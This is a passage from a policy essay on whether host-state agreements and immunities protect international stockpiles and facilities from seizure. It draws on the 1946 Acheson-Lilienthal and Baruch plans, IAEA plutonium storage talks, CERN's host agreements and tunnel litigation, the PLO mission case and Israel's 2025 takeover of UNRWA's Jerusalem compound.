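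A host-state agreement with full immunities would make seizure a breach of an explicit promise, so the loss of trust rises from 5 to 30 and L becomes 40. The breach would also be easier to prove, which would help other governments justify sanctions at home, so p rises to 25%. The usable share falls slightly, to 50%, because the agency would still own any stock the host shipped abroad, and careful buyers would stay away. The host would now gain 50 from seizure and expect to lose 65, so it should leave the stock alone.

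| Case | Gain (V × s) | L | p × P | Result for the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 15 | 10 | Gains 35 |
| Agreement with immunities | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 40 | 25 | Loses 15 |
| Same agreement, but the government looks only one year ahead | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 4 | 25 | Gains 21 |
| Same agreement, but a crisis makes the asset ten times as valuable | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 | 40 | 25 | Gains 435 |
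| Same crisis, but the host can barely use the asset without foreign suppliers | 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 | 40 | 25 | Loses 15 |

The immunity mainly affects L. It can also raise p somewhat. It reduces s if the host wants to sell the asset, but hardly at all if the host wants to use it at home. It does not change V, and P depends on what other states can and will do. The last row shows the effect of a different kind of protection, the black boxes and divided production that the German plan and Urenco relied on. These measures affect s directly.

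The result in the second row is sensitive to the assumed loss of trust. If the agreement had raised that loss only to 10, instead of 30, the expected cost would have been 45, still less than the gain from seizure. There is no good measure of how much trust a government loses by breaking a host-state agreement, so supporters and sceptics can both choose a number that suits them.

The third row assumes that the costs in L build up evenly over ten years. A government that expects to lose power within a year counts only a tenth of them. A stable government's promise may therefore do much less to deter a successor that expects to lose power soon.

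### When the stakes are highest

The main objection to this view is that reputation matters least when the stakes are highest. Guzman accepts this, and expects international law to influence war and arms less than more ordinary business. In the crisis in the fourth row, L would have to be 475 instead of 40 for the host to be indifferent about seizing the stockpile, and a clause about confiscation is unlikely to add that much. A crisis may also lead the government to give less weight to the future, which would shrink L just as V grows.

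Supporters of legal status can reply that most hosts never reach that point. A host is much more likely to face a budget shortfall, a quarrel with the agency or a winter in which its own reactors are short of fuel. The gain from seizure is then modest, and the consequences of breaching an immunity may well outweigh it. If Chayes and Chayes are right, most governments will not even compare the two, because no official will propose taking the property. The founders can make seizure less likely still by choosing a stable host with little use for the asset, as Germany intended.

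This is a good reply, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. Kazakhstan's good behaviour as a host is weak evidence for the same reason, since it might have left the stockpile alone without any agreement. The founders of a stockpile may not mind, so long as the property is safe. But anyone who copies the agreement for a more tempting asset, or for a host less content with the arrangement, could be relying on an untested protection.

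The reply is also less reassuring when a single seizure would do more damage. If one host in fifty took a stock of reactor fuel, the others would lose some money and would probably have time to respond. But if that host took an enrichment plant it could run, it might have enough material for a bomb within months.

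## The view that dispersal and force protect a stockpile, and law only marks the breach

People who doubt that legal status can stop a determined government assume that some host will eventually seize what it holds. They would spread the stockpile over many countries, prepare a response, and use the law mainly to make a seizure unmistakable. A group of American consultants worked out this view in 1946, ten years before the IAEA had a Statute.

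### A plan that expected seizures

In January 1946, when only the United States could make atomic bombs, its State Department asked five consultants how an international body might control the technology. The group was chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, and included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, the plants that made material for bombs, and the stockpiles. The report is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that appointed the consultants.

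The consultants rejected a system based on inspection alone. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what a government meant to do with it. If only the authority could lawfully run such a reactor, anyone else who built one would already be in breach, and nobody would need to judge their intentions. The same applied to opening a uranium mine, which they called a "red light". They also thought no sign of danger could be clearer than interference with an international plant.

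The consultants did not believe that the authority could defend its plants against the host country. They thought a UN guard might be desirable but would be "little more than a token". They wrote that "the real protection" was that other nations would have similar plants and stocks on their own soil, so a seizure need not put those nations at a disadvantage. They wanted the authority's charter to include a plan for where to place its property, so that a "strategic balance" between nations would survive even if the United Nations collapsed.

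They estimated that a host would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. To keep that period long, the authority would hold small stocks and choose less dangerous plant designs. It would also store material in low concentrations or denature it by mixing in something that makes it unsuitable for bombs. Governments and companies could lease denatured fuel for power reactors. A government that diverted the fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

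Other countries would use the time to arm. The consultants told their own government that it would have time, "if we take over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare". The remedy for a seizure was therefore for each of the other governments to seize whatever was on its own territory. The authority's legal title would matter only until the first serious breach.

In the seizure inequality, matching stocks elsewhere reduce the asset's value to the host, and low concentrations reduce the share the host can use. A clear rule makes punishment more likely, but the consultants did not rely on punishment.

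### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, did rely on it. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), which he presented on 14 June, kept the international authority and the spread of plants and stockpiles, but he also wanted the treaty to fix severe penalties in advance for a list of violations. One listed violation was seizing any property that the authority owned or licensed, so the penalties would also have covered plants in national or private hands.

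Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto penalties. Baruch wanted them to give up the veto in these cases because there would be no time for long debates. He thought a government that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He also suggested that individuals could face punishment based on the principles of the Nuremberg trials.

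Without the veto, a permanent member could no longer block a vote for penalties against itself or an ally. That would matter most if the host were a small country allied with a permanent member. If the host were the United States or the Soviet Union, other countries could vote for penalties but could hardly impose them without a major war.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a draft treaty that banned the production and use of atomic weapons. Its parties would destroy their existing weapons, which only the United States had, within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six. Gromyko was still defending the draft two years later, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), where he described the authority Baruch had proposed as "a sort of international trust" under American control. When critics objected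 that a state might break a simple ban, he replied that the same was true of any treaty.

Gromyko's arguments may not fully explain the deadlock. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the introduction to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents from the University of Maryland Digital Archive.

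### Where the stockpiles would go

The two governments disagreed about where stockpiles should be because they disagreed about who should own them. The Americans wanted the treaty to spread the authority's plants and stocks around the world. The Soviet Union proposed that governments keep their own mines and plants, subject to inspection and accounting of the material, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947). Each country's stock would have stayed at home, leaving no international stock to place. In September 1947 the Commission adopted its second report, with the Soviet Union voting against and Poland abstaining, but it never agreed on a list of sites.

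Even friendly governments would have found it hard to agree on a list of host countries, because the plants that made plutonium would also produce a great deal of heat and, in time, electricity. Barnard and colleagues accepted that countries short of coal and water power would want the plants most, but insisted that they be allocated among countries on strategic grounds. Each host government could then choose the site within its own borders. To maintain the strategic balance, a rich country might therefore have received a power station it hardly needed while a poor one went without.

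The period before the balance existed was a bigger problem. American plants would keep running while the authority surveyed the world's uranium and built plants elsewhere. The consultants assured their government that if the plan broke down during this period, the United States would be in a favourable position. That was a good argument for the plan in Washington, but it also gave Moscow a good reason to refuse. The Soviet Union, which did not test its own bomb until August 1949, would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists early on and then wait years for the plants that were supposed to protect it.

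### What survived in the IAEA's Statute

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency, to which the nuclear powers would contribute some of their uranium and other nuclear material. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* reports that 81 nations unanimously approved the agency's Statute in October 1956, but that by 1958 it was politically impracticable for the agency to start some of its main tasks.

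Part of the 1946 plan survives in Article IX.H of the Statute, which requires the IAEA to protect the materials it holds against forcible seizure. The agency must also spread out its plutonium and enriched uranium so that no country or region has a large concentration. Another article allows the agency to employ guards.

Baruch's proposed penalties were not adopted. If a state misuses material it has received through the agency, the Board of Governors can suspend assistance, ask for the material back and report the state to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

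The uranium bank in Kazakhstan keeps all its uranium in one building, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against concentration. The rule covers uranium at any level of enrichment, but the Statute does not define a large amount, and 90 tonnes is little compared with what the world's 400 or so power reactors use. A better defence is that low enrichment provides much of the protection that dispersal was meant to provide. Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant, so it would have to build one or find a willing partner to turn the uranium into bomb material. Storing weapons-grade uranium in one place would be much harder to justify.

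Article XII.A.5 covers material that states recover from used reactor fuel, chiefly plutonium. Where the agency applies safeguards, it can require a state to deposit any of this material it does not need for peaceful use, to prevent stockpiling. The agency must return the material promptly when the state requests it for peaceful use. The deposits would form a supervised stockpile, since the state would presumably still own them.

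### The plutonium storage talks

The agency had not used this power by the late 1970s, when several countries were separating plutonium from used fuel or planning to. In 1977, its staff suggested in the IAEA Bulletin that it consider using the power. The IAEA study behind this suggestion favoured one system for all countries, which would regulate the release of plutonium for domestic use as well as export. Kupp (1983), in *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage*, called separated plutonium "an easy target for diversion".

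An expert group started work in December 1978 and spent three years on a single scheme for international plutonium storage. Early in 1982 a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive scheme, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original. The experts sent all three schemes to the Board without recommending any (de Montmollin 1983, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*), and no international store ever opened. Turrentine (1983), an American arms-control official, writes in *International Plutonium Storage* that some participants broke ranks.

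Much of the difficulty comes from Article XII.A.5, which does not settle who decides how much plutonium a state needs or what the state must show to get its deposit back. If the agency had to return plutonium whenever a state asked, a government that wanted a bomb could withdraw its stock lawfully, and the withdrawal would give little warning. If the agency could ask what the plutonium was for and refuse to release it, that government would have to take it by force, which would be a clear warning. But the agency could then also delay fuel for an ordinary power company, so states would have less reason to deposit anything.

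Governments that supported the talks still wanted to keep some control. At the IAEA's General Conference in 1980, France backed the expert group but asked other countries to respect national decisions that had good technical and economic grounds. Potential hosts also wanted to limit what they would store. In March 1982 a British minister told the UK Parliament that Britain expected to store only plutonium from fuel reprocessed in Britain (*Plutonium storage*).

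The owner and the host are often different countries. At the end of 2016 Japan had 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium at home and 37.1 tonnes abroad, according to *The Other Fissile Material* (2018), a report from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. An owner with plutonium abroad already depends on the host to send it back. Under a strict storage scheme it would also need the agency's permission, and it might reasonably worry that either could refuse. Iran has a more extreme version of this concern about sending its uranium abroad.

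The figures in *The Other Fissile Material* also show how little dispersal there has been. Britain, France, Russia and the United States held about 97% of the 333 tonnes of plutonium in civil stocks or declared surplus to military needs. They held this much because they had built the plants that separate plutonium, not because anyone planned it as a safeguard. All four already have nuclear weapons, so seizing a foreign owner's plutonium would add little to their military power. For plutonium, choosing hosts with little to gain from seizure may be safer than choosing many hosts.

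### Whether the warning comes in time

A warning is useful only if other governments can act on it before the host can use what it has taken. The consultants expected those governments to have a year or more. Baruch thought it might be much less, and the IAEA's experts of 2005 allowed only a few months for an enrichment plant. Arbitration like that in the Kazakh agreement would probably come too late, so other governments would have to decide quickly for themselves whether a breach had occurred.

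They would lose some of that time if the breach were unclear, which could happen if a host used the agreement's emergency exception. On this view, narrowing that exception should therefore matter more than strengthening the ban on confiscation. In 1946 the consultants tried to avoid arguments over what counts as a breach by making the activity itself illegal, whatever the reason for it.

The time other governments need also depends on whether they want to stop the host or only keep up with it. To stop it, they have to notice the seizure, agree on a response and carry it out before the host has a weapon. To keep up, they mainly need to follow quickly. Suppose two countries have identical plants and each would need 12 months to make its first bombs. If one seizes its plant on 1 January and the other follows six weeks later, the first has a six-week lead. The lead would be the same if the work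 took only three months.

But if the first country had secretly done half of the work already, it would have bombs by July, and the second would have none until the middle of the following February. In a crisis, each government might also seize its own plant because it feared the other was about to do the same. Countries with no plant could not keep up and would depend on their allies.

### More hosts to trust

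Dispersal also creates more chances for a seizure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each host has a 2% chance of seizing its share over some period, whatever the others do.

| | One host | Ten hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one seizure | 2% | 18% |
| Share of the stock lost in one seizure | All | One tenth |
| Average share of the stock lost | 2% | 2% |

The founders lose the same amount on average, but with ten hosts they have many more small losses and almost no chance of losing everything. Spreading the stock this way works well for reactor fuel, because nine tenths of a fuel bank is still useful. It also works well if the danger is that one country gets far ahead of the others, which was the consultants' main worry.

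Dispersal is a bad exchange if a small part of the stock is enough to do the harm. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If the founders divided the 333 tonnes equally among a hundred stores, each would hold about 3.3 tonnes, enough for about 400 bombs. Dispersal would give a hundred governments the means to build an arsenal, and the founders would have to trust all of them.

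Supporters of dispersal can reply that the 2% should not stay fixed, because a tenth of the stock is less tempting than all of it, especially if the neighbours have a tenth each. They can also say that the plan already assumes one host may cheat, so nobody has to trust them all. These are fair points about large powers with similar plants, but they help little with plutonium, where even a hundredth of the stock would be worth seizing.

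The consultants also replied that every system of control involved some risk, which had to be compared with the risk of having no control at all. Without an international authority, governments would own the dangerous plants themselves, so they would not need to seize anything. This argument was strong in 1946, but it is weaker for a body that can choose between one reliable host and ten doubtful ones, as the IAEA more or less could with its fuel bank.

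That leaves force. Baruch thought it essential, and the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues also relies on it, in the form of a coalition willing to enforce the treaty. Force is most useful against hosts weaker than the enforcers. If the enforcers are willing to act, a threat may protect even a stock kept in one place, as NATO hoped when it threatened air strikes over the heavy weapons around Sarajevo in 1994. A threat against a great power is much less believable, so other countries would have to depend on the plants and stocks they had at home.

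## The view that immunities are for courts and creditors, and the record of CERN

Some people think the immunity clauses on confiscation and expropriation stop judges, tax offices and creditors, who can do nothing without legal authority, but were never a defence against a government that has decided to take something.

The agreements give this view some support. Functional necessity entitles an organisation to the immunities its work requires, and most obstacles to that work are routine administrative ones. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche Nucléaire* (1955) gave CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, its legal status in Switzerland. Most of its 31 articles deal with matters such as taxes, customs, bank accounts, residence permits, social insurance and the military service of CERN's Swiss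 staff, and only one paragraph mentions confiscation.

Judges describe the purpose of immunities more broadly. In *Eiffage S.A., et autres c. Suisse* (2009), a case about CERN, the European Court of Human Rights held that immunities exist so that organisations can function properly without unilateral interference by individual governments. Forkel-Wirth (2016), in a presentation on CERN's radiation safety, similarly described them as a way to keep any single member state from influencing the laboratory directly. The sceptics therefore seem to be wrong about the purpose of immunities, though they may still be right about their effects.

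### Goldsmith and Posner on why states keep rules

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner made the general case for scepticism in *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999). Customary law consists of rules that states are supposed to follow even without a treaty. Goldsmith and Posner examined four areas of it, including diplomatic immunity, and concluded that most of the supposed rules were a "pure coincidence of interest", meaning that each state did what suited it and lawyers then described the pattern as law.

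Goldsmith and Posner explained much of the rest by repeated dealings between pairs of states, such as the reciprocity that protects embassies. Such reciprocity lasts only while both states care about their future dealings and neither has an overwhelming reason to break the rule. They doubted that it could sustain a rule among many states at once.

A host-state agreement does not fit this pattern well, because the international body cannot itself retaliate and each member state would rather leave a quarrel with the host to another member. On this reasoning, hosts leave international property alone mainly because they do not want it. The 1999 article was about customary international law, not treaties such as host-state agreements, but Goldsmith and Posner extended their argument to treaties in *The Limits of International Law* (2005).

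International lawyers can reasonably reply that a rule may constrain states in the short term and still reflect their long-term interest, as *Translation of Common Sense*, a later article on customary law, points out. Switzerland, for instance, hosts dozens of international organisations in Geneva, and if it raided one, the others would start to doubt that their own buildings were safe. It might therefore respect an immunity even in a year when doing so cost it money. Guzman's argument about reputation leads to the same conclusion.

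The two sides differ mainly over L, the term in the seizure inequality for the host's legal and diplomatic losses. A sceptic would say that the agreement adds almost nothing to L, because if Switzerland took an accelerator, the other members would be angry about losing it, whatever the treaty said about confiscation. The lawyers answer that a clear promise makes it easier for those members to agree that they have been wronged, and harder for the host to make excuses.

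### CERN's agreements with its two hosts

Twelve states founded CERN in 1953 for pure research. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate (Taittinger, 1972). CERN began on 40 hectares of Swiss land on the French border. It doubled the site in 1965 with land leased from France for a symbolic rent, and in 1971 France promised 411 hectares more for a larger accelerator.

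Article 6 of the Swiss agreement has two paragraphs. The first protects CERN and its property from every form of legal action, wherever the property is and whoever holds it, unless CERN's Council or its delegate formally waives the immunity. The second protects the property from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other seizure or interference by any public authority "de quelque nature que ce soit" (of whatever kind). Unlike the 1946 Convention, the second paragraph does not list the branches of government, but its wording is wide enough to include parliament.

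CERN or Switzerland can take a dispute about their agreement to a three-member tribunal, which they were to set up as soon as the agreement came into force. A tribunal that already exists could start work at once, whereas the one in the Kazakh agreement might take fifteen months to assemble. But if Switzerland left its seat empty, nobody else could fill it, because the President of the ICJ can choose only the chair.

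Switzerland can also end the agreement on two years' notice if talks on revising it fail. The *Host State Act* (2007) allows the Swiss government to rescind such agreements or withdraw immunities when an organisation abuses them, though the agreement's notice period would presumably still bind Switzerland.

France signed its own agreement with CERN in September 1965 and revised it in June 1972. Taittinger says the revision extended CERN's legal status from the leased land to all of France, partly to avoid awkward differences from the Swiss rules. Inviolability covers only CERN's buildings, enclosed land and underground installations, so French officials may enter its open fields without permission.

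The site is not extraterritorial. A separate treaty between the two hosts, the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), applies Swiss law on the Swiss side and French law on the French side, except where the agreements with CERN provide otherwise. When someone commits an offence on one side, that country's police may in urgent cases make arrests and seize evidence on the other. They must respect CERN's rights and hand over whatever they seize to the local police.

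CERN's staff and equipment also travel to its other member states, so it drew up the *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities of the European Organization for Nuclear Research* (2004). Article 5 forbids seizure by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action. The protocol gives CERN less protection from lawsuits than the Swiss agreement does, since national courts may hear claims over road accidents and enforce arbitration awards against it. However, the paragraph on seizure has no matching exception for awards, so it is unclear what a creditor who won an award could collect. If the protocol conflicts with a host state's own agreement with CERN, the host state's agreement prevails.

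The last important change concerned radiation. CERN (2010) told its Council that its facilities were technically a single installation, but that different safety rules applied on each side of the border. A joint agreement with both hosts, in force since September 2011, replaced those separate rules. CERN writes its own safety rules, and the French and Swiss authorities certify that these protect people as effectively as national rules would. The authorities also inspect the site, normally on dates agreed with CERN. This gives the hosts real influence over safety, although CERN keeps the main responsibility for running the machines.

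### What the hosts reserved for their own security

All these agreements allow the hosts to protect themselves, and so does an emergency agreement between the same three parties, which the United Nations (2016) has published in English.

| Agreement | What a government may do | What it owes CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1955 (Article 26) | Take all useful precautions for Swiss security | Contact CERN as soon as circumstances allow, to agree how to protect its interests |
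| France, 1965 and 1972 (Article XXII) | Take useful measures for French security | Nothing in Taittinger's summary, which mentions only CERN's duty to cooperate |
| Between the two hosts, 1965 (Article V) | Take whatever measures its civil or military authorities judge necessary | Consultation is optional |
| Other member states, 2004 (Article 15) | Take precautionary measures for its security | Contact CERN, unless that is impracticable |
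| Radiation safety, 2010 (Article 10) | Take useful measures, which may include asking CERN to suspend operations | As in the Swiss and French agreements |
| Emergencies, 2016 (Article 3) | Enter after a serious accident, and take command if it considers its security in danger | Tell CERN without delay, and consult it about methods |

Under the Swiss clause, nothing in the agreement affects the government's right to take these precautions, and that includes Article 6. The government also decides for itself when its security requires them. This goes well beyond the emergency exception for the uranium bank, which lets Kazakh officials enter but leaves the ban on confiscation in place. On its face, the Swiss clause could override such a ban.

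The provision is probably narrower than that suggests. "Precautions" naturally describes closing a road, evacuating a building or removing a dangerous radioactive source, but not keeping a machine and using it. The duty to agree on protecting CERN's interests also implies that CERN will still have interests afterwards. If Switzerland took the property for its own benefit, CERN could argue before the tribunal that this was not a precaution. The 2010 agreement also supports the narrower reading. Its only example of a security measure is a request to stop the machines, so its drafters were probably thinking about accidents.

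These limits would be much weaker if the property mattered to national security. A government holding weapons-grade uranium for an international body could plausibly argue that moving it to an army base was a precaution against a hostile neighbour. A tribunal might eventually disagree. Sceptics can fairly cite the clause as evidence that governments promise not to interfere but keep the power to do so when they think it important. CERN's founders could easily accept such a clause because they were not building anything the military would want.

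### The contractors who dug the tunnel

The agreements have held up very well against private claims. In February 1983 CERN hired five companies to dig a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel for its next accelerator. The work ran into difficulties, and the companies wanted more money. Their contract required arbitration of disputes, so they began proceedings in May 1986 and claimed 430 million Swiss francs. In December 1991 the arbitrators awarded them about 44.6 million, roughly a tenth of the claim, for the cost of speeding up the work.

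The companies asked Switzerland's highest court to annul the award. In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (1992), the Swiss Federal Tribunal held that it could not hear the appeal because Article 6 gave CERN absolute immunity. Foreign states lose their immunity when they act commercially, but the court found that this exception does not apply to international organisations. CERN had not waived its immunity by agreeing to arbitration either, because it had designed the arbitration clause to keep national courts out. The court described the duty to offer contractors another way to settle disputes as the counterpart of the immunity.

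The first arbitrators had refused to consider the costs of the subcontractors, who had no contract with CERN. The companies therefore acquired the subcontractors' claims and tried again in 1993. A second panel decided in 1997 that the arbitration clause did not cover these claims. Most of its members added that CERN could not simply refuse to deal with the claims, because Article 24 of the Swiss agreement required it to provide a suitable way of settling private disputes. Within weeks, the companies asked for a third arbitration, and CERN refused outright.

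The companies then asked the Swiss government to compel CERN to take part. The government declined in January 2004, finding that the companies had lost the chance to recover these costs because of their own mistakes in the first arbitration. The Federal Tribunal agreed. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the companies' complaint, noting that they had freely accepted the arbitration clause. It also held that they could not rely on Article 24, because only Switzerland and CERN were parties to the agreement.

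In 23 years of litigation, the companies never got a national court to examine what CERN owed them. This is strong evidence that the immunity works against private parties. It may even protect CERN too much, since no tribunal ever properly ruled on the subcontractors' claims. But the companies were seeking money rather than possession of an accelerator.

One of the five companies was Swiss, but the Swiss government still declined to pressure CERN on its behalf. This is weak evidence for people who trust legal status to restrain a host, because the government thought the companies were wrong and had little to gain by helping them.

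### Why nobody has taken an accelerator

Neither of CERN's hosts, France and Switzerland, is known to have tried to seize its machines in more than seventy years, and they have had little reason to. Both are members of CERN, so their physicists already use the machines, and CERN publishes the results. A host that seized them would also have to replace the money and expertise that come from the other members.

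Geography makes seizure even less attractive. About three quarters of the tunnel is in France and a quarter in Switzerland, according to the Swiss Federal Tribunal. A particle beam has to go all the way round, so neither country could run the ring alone. In the seizure inequality, s (the share of the asset's value that the host can use) is therefore close to zero. The border would protect CERN in this way even without Article 6, much as divided production protects Urenco's partners.

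CERN's record therefore provides little evidence about whether its immunities could restrain a host that wanted the property. A better test would involve property that one government could use alone and had some reason to want.

### A Swiss creditor and Russia's uranium

Weapons uranium is more tempting than an accelerator, and in 2000 a creditor held up a large supply of it. The United States had agreed in 1993 to buy, over twenty years, 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Russia diluted the uranium to reactor fuel before shipping it. GAO's *U.S. Purchase of Russian Uranium* (2000), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, put Russia's expected income at about $12 billion.

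Noga, a trading company in Geneva, claimed that Russia owed it $800 million for goods delivered in the early 1990s. According to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Protects Russian 'HEU Deal' Assets* (2000), arbitrators in Sweden agreed in January 2000 that Russia owed the company money, which Russia disputed. Noga also went to a federal court in Kentucky to seize assets connected with the uranium deal. In mid-May Russia stopped the uranium shipments, presumably because it feared that a US court would give the uranium, or the payment for it, to Noga.

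President Bill Clinton signed *Executive Order 13159* on 21 June 2000, and it took effect just after midnight. He declared a national emergency over the risk that Russian bomb material would spread, and "blocked" all Russian government property in the United States that was directly related to the deal. Blocking is normally a sanction that freezes property so that nobody can move it without the government's permission. Here the government could permit the deal's shipments and payments while keeping everyone else away from the property. The order also voided any court attachment of the property that the government had not authorised. On 23 June a Russian deputy minister announced that deliveries could resume the following week.

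A creditor had interrupted one of the most important disarmament programmes of the period for about six weeks, without seizing any uranium. Protection from creditors is well worth having, even if immunities provide nothing else. Russia was vulnerable because it owned the assets, and states generally have less protection than international organisations when they trade. If a state still owns the goods in a supervised international stockpile, its creditors may likewise try to seize them unless the host provides special protection.

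Russia's protection came from the American president's order, not from treaty immunity. The president could withdraw that protection, and the order stated that it created no rights enforceable against the United States. He could have used the same legal power to keep Russia, as well as Noga, from the assets. Washington had no wish to do so, because it wanted the uranium out of Russian weapons and was already getting it. Obama blocked the same class of assets again in 2012 with *Executive Order 13617*.

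A sceptic would expect this result. The law stopped the creditor, but Russia relied on American interests for protection from the American government. Someone who trusts legal status could accept this and reply that a treaty would have given Russia more security than a presidential order. The planners of 1946 would not have disputed the value of keeping creditors out. All three views can accept that immunities work well against creditors. They disagree about whether immunities protect property from governments, and only cases in which the host wanted the property can provide useful evidence on that.

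## Have immunities stopped a host government that wanted the property?

A treaty with the UN has restrained a powerful host government at least once. In 1988, a judge in New York refused to let the US government close a mission there. Since then, UN bodies have lost offices, computers, vehicles and fuel to authorities that either wanted the property or wanted to remove the UN as an obstacle. The three views explain these cases differently.

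### The PLO mission in New York

The UN General Assembly made the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) an observer in 1974, and the PLO kept a mission in Manhattan to attend UN meetings. In December 1987 Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which made it illegal to run a PLO office anywhere under American jurisdiction from 21 March 1988, regardless of other laws. The UN said that closing the mission would break the Headquarters Agreement, the 1947 treaty that governs its New York site. The treaty bars the United States from obstructing people whom the UN has invited on official business, and the PLO would have struggled to do its work as an observer without an office. The UN did not own the mission's premises, so the dispute was about whether the PLO could stay, not about an attempt to take UN property.

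The UN first tried international procedures, with little result. Under the Headquarters Agreement, disputes go to three arbitrators, but the United States would not name one. On 2 March 1988 the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the United States had to. The Court answered unanimously on 26 April that it did, but the United States still did not go to arbitration.

Meanwhile, the Justice Department had asked a federal court in New York to order the mission closed. Judge Edmund Palmieri refused on 29 June, in *United States v. Palestine Liberation Organization*. In American law a treaty and an act of Congress have equal rank, so the later one prevails if they conflict. However, judges read an act to avoid a conflict unless Congress has clearly shown that it means to override the treaty. The Anti-Terrorism Act mentioned neither the UN mission nor the Headquarters Agreement, and Palmieri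 held that its general wording was not clear enough. The government decided in August not to appeal, and the mission stayed open.

The court could protect the mission because Congress had told the Attorney General to enforce the act through the courts. Much like a creditor, he needed a judge's order. Immunities that bind judges therefore also restrain the government, not just courts and creditors, when officials need such an order to act.

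Congress could have overridden this protection by passing a second act that named the mission, and Palmieri would have had to apply it. The government was divided, since the State Department had warned that closing the mission would breach the treaty. A more united government might have appealed or gone back to Congress.

Two other decisions by the same administration help show what the treaty contributed. In September 1987 the State Department ordered the Palestine Information Office in Washington to close. The Headquarters Agreement did not cover that office, and the courts upheld the order. In November 1988 the department refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, who wanted to address the General Assembly. The UN's lawyers considered the refusal a breach of the Headquarters Agreement, but the department did not need a judge's permission for it. The Assembly moved its debate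 to Geneva so that Arafat could speak.

| Decision | Did the treaty apply? | Did the government need a court order? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the Washington office | No | No | Office closed |
| Close the New York mission | Yes | Yes | Mission stayed open |
| Refuse Arafat's visa | Yes, according to the UN | No | Visa refused |

The treaty seems to have made a difference, but only where a judge could apply it. The three decisions are close to a controlled comparison, because the same administration was dealing with the same organisation within about fifteen months. Still, three decisions are too few to prove anything, and the government may have cared more about some than others.

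Not every court would have done the same. *Protecting UNRWA* (2026), an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, describes a case in which a Philippine court issued a search warrant after an accusation that World Health Organization staff had abused their privileges. The country's Supreme Court revoked the warrant on the ground that such accusations were a matter for the foreign ministry. That kind of ruling protects an international body from police who act without the foreign ministry's support, but it would not help if the ministry also wanted the search.

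### UNRWA's headquarters in East Jerusalem

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees, runs schools, clinics and relief programmes. Its East Jerusalem headquarters stood in Sheikh Jarrah, which Israel captured in 1967. Israel regards all of Jerusalem as its territory, while the UN and most states consider the eastern part occupied.

Israel had long accused UNRWA of bias, and after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 it accused some of the agency's employees of taking part. On 28 October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws to end UNRWA's operations. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025* (2025) describes what followed. In November Israel declared that its 1967 agreement to cooperate with UNRWA had ended. On 24 January 2025 it gave the agency until 30 January, the day the laws took effect, to leave its premises in East Jerusalem. The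 agency's staff left the headquarters, but the UN did not give up the site.

The General Assembly had by then asked the International Court of Justice what Israel owed the UN in the occupied territories. Ten months after the request, the Court concluded in *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025) that Israel must respect the immunities of the UN's premises and property both in occupied territory and on its own, and that armed conflict does not suspend them. Israel may decide whether the UN works on its own territory, but it may not decide this alone in occupied territory. It must pursue any complaints about the UN through the established legal procedures. The Court did not say whether Israel had broken these rules, because the Assembly had not asked it to.

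Less than seven weeks later, on 8 December 2025, police and municipal officials forced their way into the compound. Lazzarini (2025), then the head of UNRWA, wrote that they brought trucks and forklifts, cut all communications, took furniture and computer equipment, and replaced the UN flag with an Israeli one. Israel could take the property without going to court because it had police and the agency had only private guards.

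On 29 December the Knesset amended the law. Arab News' *UN could take Israel to top court* (2026) reports that the amendments banned the supply of electricity, water, telecommunications and banking to UNRWA, and let the authorities take possession of land and buildings it used. On 8 January 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wrote to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, demanding that Israel repeal the laws and return what it had taken. He warned that the UN could otherwise take the dispute to the ICJ under the 1946 Convention. *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to world court* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, replied that Israel was "not fazed".

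Bulldozers demolished buildings in the compound on 20 January, twelve days after the letter. In May the Israeli cabinet approved plans for a military museum, an enlistment office and an office for the defence minister on the site, according to Jerusalem Story's *Israel Gets Ever Closer to Eliminating UNRWA*.

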